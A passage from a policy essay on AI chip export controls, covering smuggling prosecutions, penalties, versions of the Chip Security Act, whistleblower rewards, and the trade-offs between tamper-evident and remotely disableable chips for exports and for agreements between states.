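Several more recent cases were unproven when prosecutors announced them. The Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* (2026) describes March 2026 charges against three people accused of trying to buy millions of dollars' worth of chips and ship them through Thailand. The Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced the arrest of a technology company's owner in October. Taiwanese prosecutors indicted nine people in August and allege that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips entered China.

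### Do the penalties deter?

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a person who deliberately breaks the export rules can go to prison for up to 20 years and pay a criminal fine of up to $1 million for each violation. Without a criminal trial, BIS can also impose a civil fine of up to $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater.

A smuggler who buys $100 million worth of chips and resells them for $150 million to $200 million gains $50 million to $100 million before costs, and risks a maximum civil fine of $200 million, twice the value of the chips. By the deterrence condition in the previous section, the smuggler would need to face at least a 25% chance of paying that fine at the lower resale price, and at least 50% at the higher one. Epoch AI's median guess is that only 25% of smuggling comes to light. Even if every smuggler who was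 caught paid the maximum, the expected fine would be $50 million, which would only just cancel the profit at the lower resale price and would cancel half of it at the higher one.

Most companies run from vacant offices would not pay the maximum penalty, because they do not have $200 million. Prison is therefore the main threat to the people behind them, if US authorities can arrest them. The California sentence of a year and a day is far below the legal maximum of 20 years. One sentence is weak evidence about future cases, especially much larger ones, but it is a reason not to treat the maximum as the expected penalty.

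BIS can act faster than a court by cutting off supply. It put a hold on Super Micro's shipments to the Southeast Asian buyer long before the indictment became public, according to Epoch AI. The hold could stop the buyer from ordering more servers, though it could not bring back those already in China.

To decide when to do this, BIS relies partly on end-use checks, in which an official visits a foreign buyer to see whether the goods are where they should be. BIS has few people for these checks. In 2023, CNAS researchers pointed out that it had a single export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia. One officer could not have visited every chip buyer in the region, let alone tested servers at each site.

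In November 2026, the Commerce Department announced that exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would need a licence unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States, EconoTimes reports. Smugglers had previously exploited the lack of a licence requirement. In one Los Angeles case, prosecutors said the paperwork for shipments to Malaysia and Singapore appeared valid because exports there did not need a licence at the time. The new rule lets BIS question a buyer before the chips leave, but it also gives BIS many more applications to read, and a shell company's application may look much like an honest one.

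### The Chip Security Act

The May 2025 House version of the Chip Security Act would impose two requirements within 180 days of becoming law. Advanced chips under export control would need a way to verify their location before anyone exported them. Licence holders would have to tell BIS promptly if they had credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user, or had been the target of tampering, including attempts to disable or fake the location check. The Commerce Department would also spend a year studying stronger mechanisms, and could require them later if they proved suitable.

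The definition of a "chip security mechanism" was broad from the start, and in the text on Congress.wiki it covers software, firmware, hardware and physical mechanisms. A tamper-evident seal could presumably count as a physical mechanism, but would not by itself have met the separate requirement for location verification.

Later versions give exporters more ways to comply.

| Version | Main requirement |
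|---|---|
| House bill, May 2025 | Location verification on every covered chip within 180 days |
| Draft amendment, July 2025 | A security mechanism, which can be a periodic on-site audit, an inventory or a certification |
| Committee version, March 2026 | Security mechanisms that may include on-site audits, legal attestations or location trackers |
| Defence-bill amendment, June 2026 | An assessment of possible mechanisms, starting on the day the law takes effect, and a report to Congress |
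| Defence bill, as reported in December 2026 | Location tracking or inventory monitoring that can prevent diversion |

The July 2025 draft, published by the House Rules Committee, was the first to mention periodic audits at the buyer's approved site. It also accepted periodic certifications by a company headquartered in the United States or its subsidiaries, and gave exporters a year instead of 180 days before they had to start reporting. That August, Huizenga offered a version for the previous year's defence bill in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*, but it did not become law.

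The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten bill by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025). The Congressional Budget Office (2026), which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, describes on-site audits, legal attestations (signed declarations by a person or company) and location trackers as possible mechanisms under this version. Exporters might therefore be able to comply by sending auditors or collecting signatures, whereas under the 2025 bill they would have had to put a location check on every chip.

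Huizenga's June 2026 *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* starts with a study, in which the Commerce Department would consult the public and the Departments of State, Defense and Energy about which mechanisms allow reliable verification. The 2025 bill started with the location requirement, and its study concerned what to add to that requirement.

These changes make the law easier to comply with and probably easier to pass. They also create a serious weakness. The law would accept audits and certifications, so an audit like the one in the dummy-server case might satisfy it, depending on how the Commerce Department writes the rules.

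The rules could close this gap by requiring auditors to obtain signatures from randomly chosen chips. The exporter or the government should choose and pay the auditor, given the allegation in Texas that smugglers recruited their own inspectors. An audit under these rules would be at least as good as a location check on the day of the visit, but a location check would also work between visits.

Under the 2025 text, anyone with an export licence or other authorisation would have to report credible information they obtain about diversion or tampering. An exporter that never looks for either will rarely obtain any. Regular location checks would provide some, but BIS would have to decide how many missing replies amount to credible information. If replies lost to a routine cable fault counted, BIS would receive thousands of useless reports.

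### Would tracking drive buyers away?

Nvidia and other chip companies have opposed the requirement. The Semiconductor Industry Association calls the mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion column by a former congressman. (The NDAA is the annual defence bill.)

Nvidia has since weakened the claim that tracking may be infeasible. At the end of November 2026, it announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips would have to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips' locations for US government audits. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* notes that Nvidia had earlier joined other companies in calling chip tracking untested. If Nvidia can require this of its customers by contract, a law requiring something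 similar is probably feasible too.

The objection that the software is untested is fairer. It may work well for a cloud company that wants to keep buying from Nvidia, but nobody has shown that it works against a buyer who runs it on one set of servers and ships another set to China. The study in the June 2026 text could test this if it included attempts to cheat the system.

The column also warns that tracking rules could drive chip buyers to China's Huawei, and cites the history of satellite exports. In 1998, Congress put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles, after reports that American companies may have helped China improve its rockets. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of American restrictions. The author, who voted for the 1998 law, now thinks it damaged the American satellite industry.

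This could happen, but his evidence doesn't show it. Townhall reports that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. Customers in China already have trouble buying Nvidia's chips lawfully, because the United States restricts the best ones and China has restricted imports of some of the others. Their choice of Huawei is weak evidence of what a buyer in Malaysia would do, since that buyer can get chips from either company. A location check is also a much lighter burden than the 1998 rules. Sales figures from countries where both companies compete freely would be better evidence.

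The sponsors argue that tracking could increase exports. The 2025 bill says that better detection of smuggling would allow more flexible export controls, with faster and larger shipments to more partner countries. This is plausible, since officials who can see where chips go have less reason to refuse a licence. But the bill only says that tracking would allow these changes, so a company that pays for tracking has no guarantee of getting licences sooner, and the new licence requirement for five countries made controls stricter.

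The cost to companies seems modest. The Congressional Budget Office expects the bill's burden on the private sector to stay below the threshold at which federal law requires special attention, a little over $200 million a year. It also estimates that the government would spend about $12 million on the bill over roughly the first five years. If an official costs $200,000 a year, that would pay for about a dozen people, enough to write rules and read reports but not to visit many data centres.

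### Progress in Congress

The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November that the Senate's version of the 2027 defence bill included the Chip Security Act and two other bills on chip exports to China. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months, and the Match Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. The House had passed its own defence bill in July by 219 votes to 206, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The two chambers then had to agree on a single text.

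On 3 December, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee approved adding all three bills to that text. Eastland, citing people familiar with the negotiations, reported that the chairman's approval was the last needed from congressional leaders and that the bills had changed little. Both chambers still had to pass the finished defence bill, and the president had to sign it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the three bills' chances looked good. But the Trump administration had not endorsed them when The Korea Times reported on them, and a similar chip-export measure had dropped out of the previous year's defence bill after Nvidia lobbied against it.

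### Rewards for informers

A smuggling operation on the scale of the dummy-server case needs many helpers. In that case, brokers, warehouse workers and a logistics company handled servers or documents, and any of them might have noticed that something was wrong. In May 2026, the Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would reward people who report such violations. The bill still has to pass the House.

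The bill, as Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced it in 2025, would pay an informer between 10% and 30% of the fines that the government collects in a large case. It would also protect informers from retaliation by their employers. A tip that led to a $100 million fine would earn the informer between $10 million and $30 million, which is probably more than a smuggler could afford to pay each warehouse worker to keep quiet.

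Informers could provide information that hardware cannot. A worker who repacks servers in unmarked boxes knows about the diversion while the chips are still switched off, weeks before a location check would detect it. The same worker could tell inspectors that the servers in the warehouse are replicas.

However, the reward depends on collecting a fine, so it should work well against a manufacturer or large reseller that can pay one. An employee who reports a shell company with no money would take the same risk for little or nothing. A minimum payment from public funds would solve this, but it might attract more false reports.

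### After a chip reports from the wrong country

The Chip Security Act would help the government find out where a chip is, or at least that it is missing, but would not switch the chip off. If 16,000 chips failed to report from Southeast Asia, the exporter would have to tell BIS, which could stop further shipments. Prosecutors could also open a case, but chips diverted to China would keep working in the meantime.

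Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor of the Act and a physicist by training, told Reuters in 2025 that advanced chips should also be unable to start without a valid export licence. He plans a separate bill to require this.

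## When is tamper evidence enough, and when must a chip be able to stop working?

If chips could not start without a valid licence, as Foster proposes, the US government could stop a smuggled chip without finding it, but it could also stop chips that were never smuggled. A seal doesn't carry this risk, because the chip keeps running after the seal breaks. Researchers disagree about when the power to stop chips is worth having.

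### Promises about the past and the future

Petrie and Aarne say the answer depends on what the operator has promised. Tamper evidence is enough when the operator only makes a claim about the past, for example that its chips did not train a model above an agreed size last year. This holds as long as nobody could tamper with a large number of chips unnoticed. The verifier can rely on the chips' records if the enclosures are intact, and reject them otherwise.

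A promise about the future is harder to secure, because the operator can keep it for years and then break it. Suppose a state promises not to train a model above the agreed size before 2035, and each of its 100,000 chips contains a component that enforces the limit. In 2032 the state has its engineers remove the component from every chip. Seals would reveal this, but the state would still have 100,000 unrestricted chips. Petrie and Aarne therefore want an enclosure that permanently disables the chip before anyone can bypass the limit.

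Many promises about the future don't need hardware to enforce them. A cloud company that promises to keep its chips in Singapore may do so because it wants to buy more chips next year. Being able to disable chips matters most when no outside penalty would deter the operator. Petrie and colleagues give the examples of terrorist groups that are indifferent to punishment and powerful states that can resist it. A shell company with no money is another example.

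### Ansari's three standards

Ansari favours tamper evidence like the IAEA's over absolute tamper-proofing, but he sets a different standard for each of his three types of attacker.

| Attacker | What the hardware should achieve | How |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial firms | Evasion costs more than compliance | Signed firmware and a start-up process that rejects altered code |
| Well-funded non-state groups | Evasion costs more than compliance, even with some physical attacks | Stronger physical protection, which is easier to build into one enclosure than into many small circuits |
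| States | An attack leaves evidence | Inspections, cutting open sample chips, and checking a chip registry for inconsistencies |

The IAEA comparison therefore applies mainly to states. But evidence alone would not stop the state that changes its mind in 2032. Ansari seems to recognize this, because he includes hardware off-switches among the core tools he recommends for a multilateral treaty. He also points out that the IAEA cannot remotely disable a nuclear facility, so a treaty with off-switches would go well beyond the IAEA model.

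### CNAS's stages

In the staged rollout that CNAS proposes, tamper evidence may be enough while inspectors can visit, and tamper-proofing comes later. The first step is an operating licence for chips bound for places with a high risk of diversion, so these chips could stop working from the beginning. At each stage, the hardware gets better at resisting attempts to remove the licence check.

CNAS also recommends matching export permissions to a chip's security features, so that better-protected chips could go to riskier places. A public prize would reward people who find security flaws in existing chips. This approach is practical because officials would learn how far they can trust the hardware before they rely on it.

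CNAS describes the early licence as an extra precaution for exports that are already planned. Approving additional exports because of it would be a mistake, since buyers in high-risk places have the strongest reason to break it.

### Chips that nobody declared

Inspectors can check seals only in data centres they know about, and a state might also have an undeclared cluster, a group of chips it has not reported. As one answer, Baker and colleagues propose tamper-proof, "compliance-locked" chips that will not run forbidden work.

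One version combines an operating licence with signed records of what the chip has computed. The verifier renews the licence only if the records show that the operator has followed the rules. Without a renewal, the chip slows itself down. A hidden data centre that broke the rules would soon become useless, even if nobody found it.

But this works only for chips that have the lock. The verifier must first find the factories that make advanced chips, and perhaps the older clusters, probably with the help of satellite images and informers. The factories are easier to find, as Ansari cites a count of fewer than two dozen making chips at the 14-nanometre level or below in 2023. The older chips are much more numerous. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly four million data-centre chips in 2023 alone.

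The lock also has to work, and Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features in current and next-generation AI chips are robust enough. In 2020, researchers including a graduate student broke a highly certified Intel security module. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies for confidential computing and secure start-up. But some products have improved. Publicly known ways to bypass the iPhone's start-up protection now work only on phones that haven't been updated for several years.

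Manufacturers have a commercial reason to limit security checks, which can slow a chip down or delay its release. Experts interviewed by Baker and colleagues said that hardware companies rarely ask leading outside researchers to attack their products. They also recommended a separate region of the chip that handles only security, which leading AI chips lack.

Between rival states, the verifier may also distrust the company that designed or made the chip, and the operator controls the building where the chip runs. A software update usually cannot fix a flaw in the silicon, and replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

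Baker and colleagues see fewer obstacles to putting the lock in the server enclosure. The operator could add it to existing chips, and its designers could put security ahead of speed. This seems the better place to start, although they list a suitable tamper-proof enclosure as an unsolved engineering problem.

### Who controls the switch?

Whoever issues the licences can refuse to renew them for reasons unrelated to smuggling or AI safety. A government might refuse in order to win a trade dispute, for example. Ansari considers this the main objection to remote disablement. He expects many states to reject a system that gives one party so much leverage, and rates its political feasibility as speculative, the lowest grade on his scale.

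Petrie and colleagues explain that an owner can block a message telling a chip to stop, so the only reliable remote off-switch is a licence that expires. A buyer could not escape this control by disconnecting the chips from the internet, because they stop working when no renewal arrives.

The licensing system could also be sabotaged. An attacker who stole the key that signs licences could license smuggled chips, and one who disabled the licensing office could stop legitimate chips from working if the outage lasted longer than their current licences. The system would be an obvious target in a war, when its owner might also be tempted to withhold licences.

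The Chinese regulator's questions to Nvidia show how buyers might react. Nvidia denies that its chips contain backdoors or kill switches. Its location software lends some support to that denial, because customers install the software themselves and an optional program is a poor way to hide a kill switch.

Operating licences would make Nvidia's denial much harder to sustain. Petrie and colleagues themselves say that a licence required for general use is effectively a remote off-switch. Nvidia could still truthfully say that its chips had no secret kill switch, but that would probably not reassure Beijing, because a disclosed off-switch could still shut down a data centre in China.

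Distrust could therefore cost American companies sales. TRT World reports that when President Trump said in December 2025 that he would allow exports of the H200 to China, analysts doubted that the Chinese authorities would let companies buy it. This is weak evidence about off-switches, because China has other reasons to prefer its own chips. Still, a government already suspicious of location tracking is unlikely to welcome a chip that needs American permission to run.

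The effect on sales also depends on what the buyer could get otherwise. A company in France that can already buy unrestricted chips would gain nothing from a licence requirement, but one that cannot buy advanced chips at all might accept it. CNAS suggests that the Commerce Department promise chipmakers better access to export markets if they add the required security features, so that licensing opens some markets even if it makes the chips less attractive in others.

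### What the designers reply

The designers of these systems have tried to limit the power of whoever controls the chips. Petrie and colleagues, for example, design the self-destruct circuit so that remote messages cannot trigger it. A foreign government could still withhold a licence, and an angry employee with a drill could still set off the circuit.

Open designs address the fear of hidden functions. Outside experts could study the published design of the processor that checks how the chip is used, then scan randomly chosen processors to see whether they match it. Petrie and Aarne also suggest running the same instructions on processors from several manufacturers and comparing the results. They warn that one compromised processor might then be enough to sabotage the chip.

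Even a perfectly honest chip can become dishonest after an update. The designers would therefore let several governments share control of updates and licences. Their power depends on how many must sign. Consider a group of five governments:

| Signatures needed for a licence | Refusals needed to stop an honest buyer | Approvals needed to license a smuggler |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
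| 5 | 1 | 5 |

If a chip needs a signature from only one of five governments to keep working, an honest buyer is well protected, but so is a smuggler with one friendly government. If it needs all five, any government can shut down any buyer by refusing to sign. Requiring three signatures is safer against both problems than leaving the decision to a single government, though it helps less if three of the five are close allies.

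Another safeguard is to let a chip keep some of its abilities when its licence runs out. Ansari describes a RAND proposal under which an unlicensed chip would run at 1% of its normal performance. Petrie and colleagues suggest always allowing small clusters, or programs that the authorities have approved as safe.

The guaranteed minimum is hard to set. A site with 100,000 chips running at 1% would have the computing power of 1,000 chips, about half as many as DeepSeek used to train V3. A minimum below 1% would be of little use to an honest owner. Petrie and Aarne add that if the guaranteed minimum has a security flaw, nobody can fix it without the owner's cooperation.

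Baker and colleagues describe a compromise in which the verifier can see which chips are licensed to run but cannot refuse licences or stop the chips. A small, known group of the operator's own chips would approve each licence request, and the verifier would monitor everything sent to and from that group. The operator would need spare approving chips in a secure place, or an attacker could shut down the whole system by destroying the originals.

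### How many honest chips would stop?

A rough calculation shows when automatic disablement might be worthwhile. Suppose 100,000 chips sit in enclosures that destroy them when someone tampers with them. At the earlier false-alarm rate of 0.1% a year, the enclosures would destroy about 400 chips by mistake over four years. Suppose also that smugglers defeat most of the enclosures, so only one diverted chip in five is destroyed.

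If smugglers divert 0.1% of the chips, the enclosures stop 20 diverted chips and destroy 400 legitimate ones. If smugglers divert 5%, the enclosures stop 1,000 diverted chips. When stopping a diverted chip is worth as much as a legitimate chip, disablement is worthwhile only if more than 2% of the chips are diverted. A government that fears how a diverted chip might be used would accept disablement at a lower share.

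Now suppose that someone can also disable all the chips remotely, and that there is a 1% chance each year, or about 4% over four years, that a thief or a government abuses this power. If the damage is permanent, the expected loss is about 4,000 chips, about four times the 1,000 diverted chips that the enclosures stop in the high-risk case.

If the abuse only interrupts the licences and the owner gets the chips running again after a week, the loss is much smaller. A week is about 0.5% of four years, so the expected loss is equivalent to about 19 chips. The real loss could be higher if a hospital depended on the chips that week. This is a strong reason to make any remotely controlled stop reversible and to leave permanent destruction to a circuit that responds only to tampering.

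### Four settings

| Setting | Can inspectors enter? | Design that fits best | Most credible consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic data centre | Yes, if the law gives them the power | Seals, cameras and attestation | Fines, prosecution or a court order to shut down |
| Export to an ally | Usually, with the host government's consent | Seals and location checks | Loss of future chips, and prosecution by the ally |
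| Export with high diversion risk | At the approved site, but not where diverted chips end up | Short operating licences, in a tamper-responsive enclosure once one is available | The licence runs out, and the buyer loses its deposit |
| Agreement between rival states | At declared sites, on negotiated terms | Seals and cameras, with licences that the verifier can see but not refuse | The other state resumes its own AI development |

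**A domestic data centre.** A national regulator has little need for an off-switch in the chip, because a court can order a company to turn off its machines and the police can enforce the order. Petrie and Aarne think even attestation with limited physical security may be enough here, since a company would struggle to hide a major effort to defeat it. The tools Ansari considers best suited to domestic regulation include cloud providers' records and identity checks on their customers, but not off-switches. The main exception is a chip that holds a valuable secret, such as a model's weights. That chip should erase the secret when someone opens the enclosure.

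When chips are exported to an ally, the buyer usually wants more of them, and the host government can help to investigate. If diversion is rare, the calculation above suggests that automatic destruction would do more harm than good. The ally would also have good reason to object to a foreign licence for chips that run its public services.

A friendly government can fall, however, and its successor might seize the data centre. Petrie and colleagues suggest that export rules could require a tamper response in case of seizure. But that response would do nothing if the new government kept using the chips without opening them. Only a licence that needs renewing could then stop the chips from working. If the exporter insists on such a licence, it should last long enough to outlast a dispute, and the ally should have a say in renewing it.

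When an export has a high risk of diversion, the chip should need a licence from its first start-up, and location checks should help decide whether to renew it. A lapsed licence is the only consequence in the table that takes effect wherever the chip is, even if no inspector can enter and the buyer has no assets.

For now, this protection would depend on firmware that a skilled attacker may be able to defeat. Ansari warns governments against passing laws that assume stronger hardware already exists. Until someone has built that hardware and tested it against serious attacks, an exporter with strong doubts about a buyer can refuse the sale.

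**An agreement between rival states.** Seals and cameras suit the declared sites, because each state's main threat is to resume its own development, and it needs early evidence of cheating to do so in time. Petrie and colleagues estimate when such an agreement would hold without any off-switch. In their model, it is stable if three conditions hold:

- The other side discovers cheating early enough that the cheater has at most a 75% chance of winning the race.
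- Both states think an uncontrolled race carries at least a 10% risk of catastrophe.
- Neither state values winning at much more than 1.5 times the value of the agreement.

These figures are consistent with a simple calculation. If the agreement is worth 1, and both losing the race and a catastrophe are worth 0, cheating is worth 0.75 × 0.9 × 1.5 ≈ 1.01, so a state at those limits would gain almost nothing by cheating. A state that thought winning was worth three times as much as the agreement would be strongly tempted to cheat, and seals would not deter it.

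Undeclared clusters are the strongest argument for locked chips in this setting, but neither state is likely to give its rival a veto over its computing power. The compromise from Baker and colleagues avoids that veto. Petrie and colleagues suggest that each state could instead lock its own chips to the agreed rules for a fixed period, with no way to undo the lock early. The states could take turns locking a small share of their chips at a time, so that neither has to trust the other with everything at once.

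A state that makes its own chips could still leave the agreement by producing unlocked ones. But if the locks on its existing chips held, it would need time to build up a new stock, and its rival could respond during that time. If the existing chips had only seals, the state could start using them for forbidden work on the day it left.
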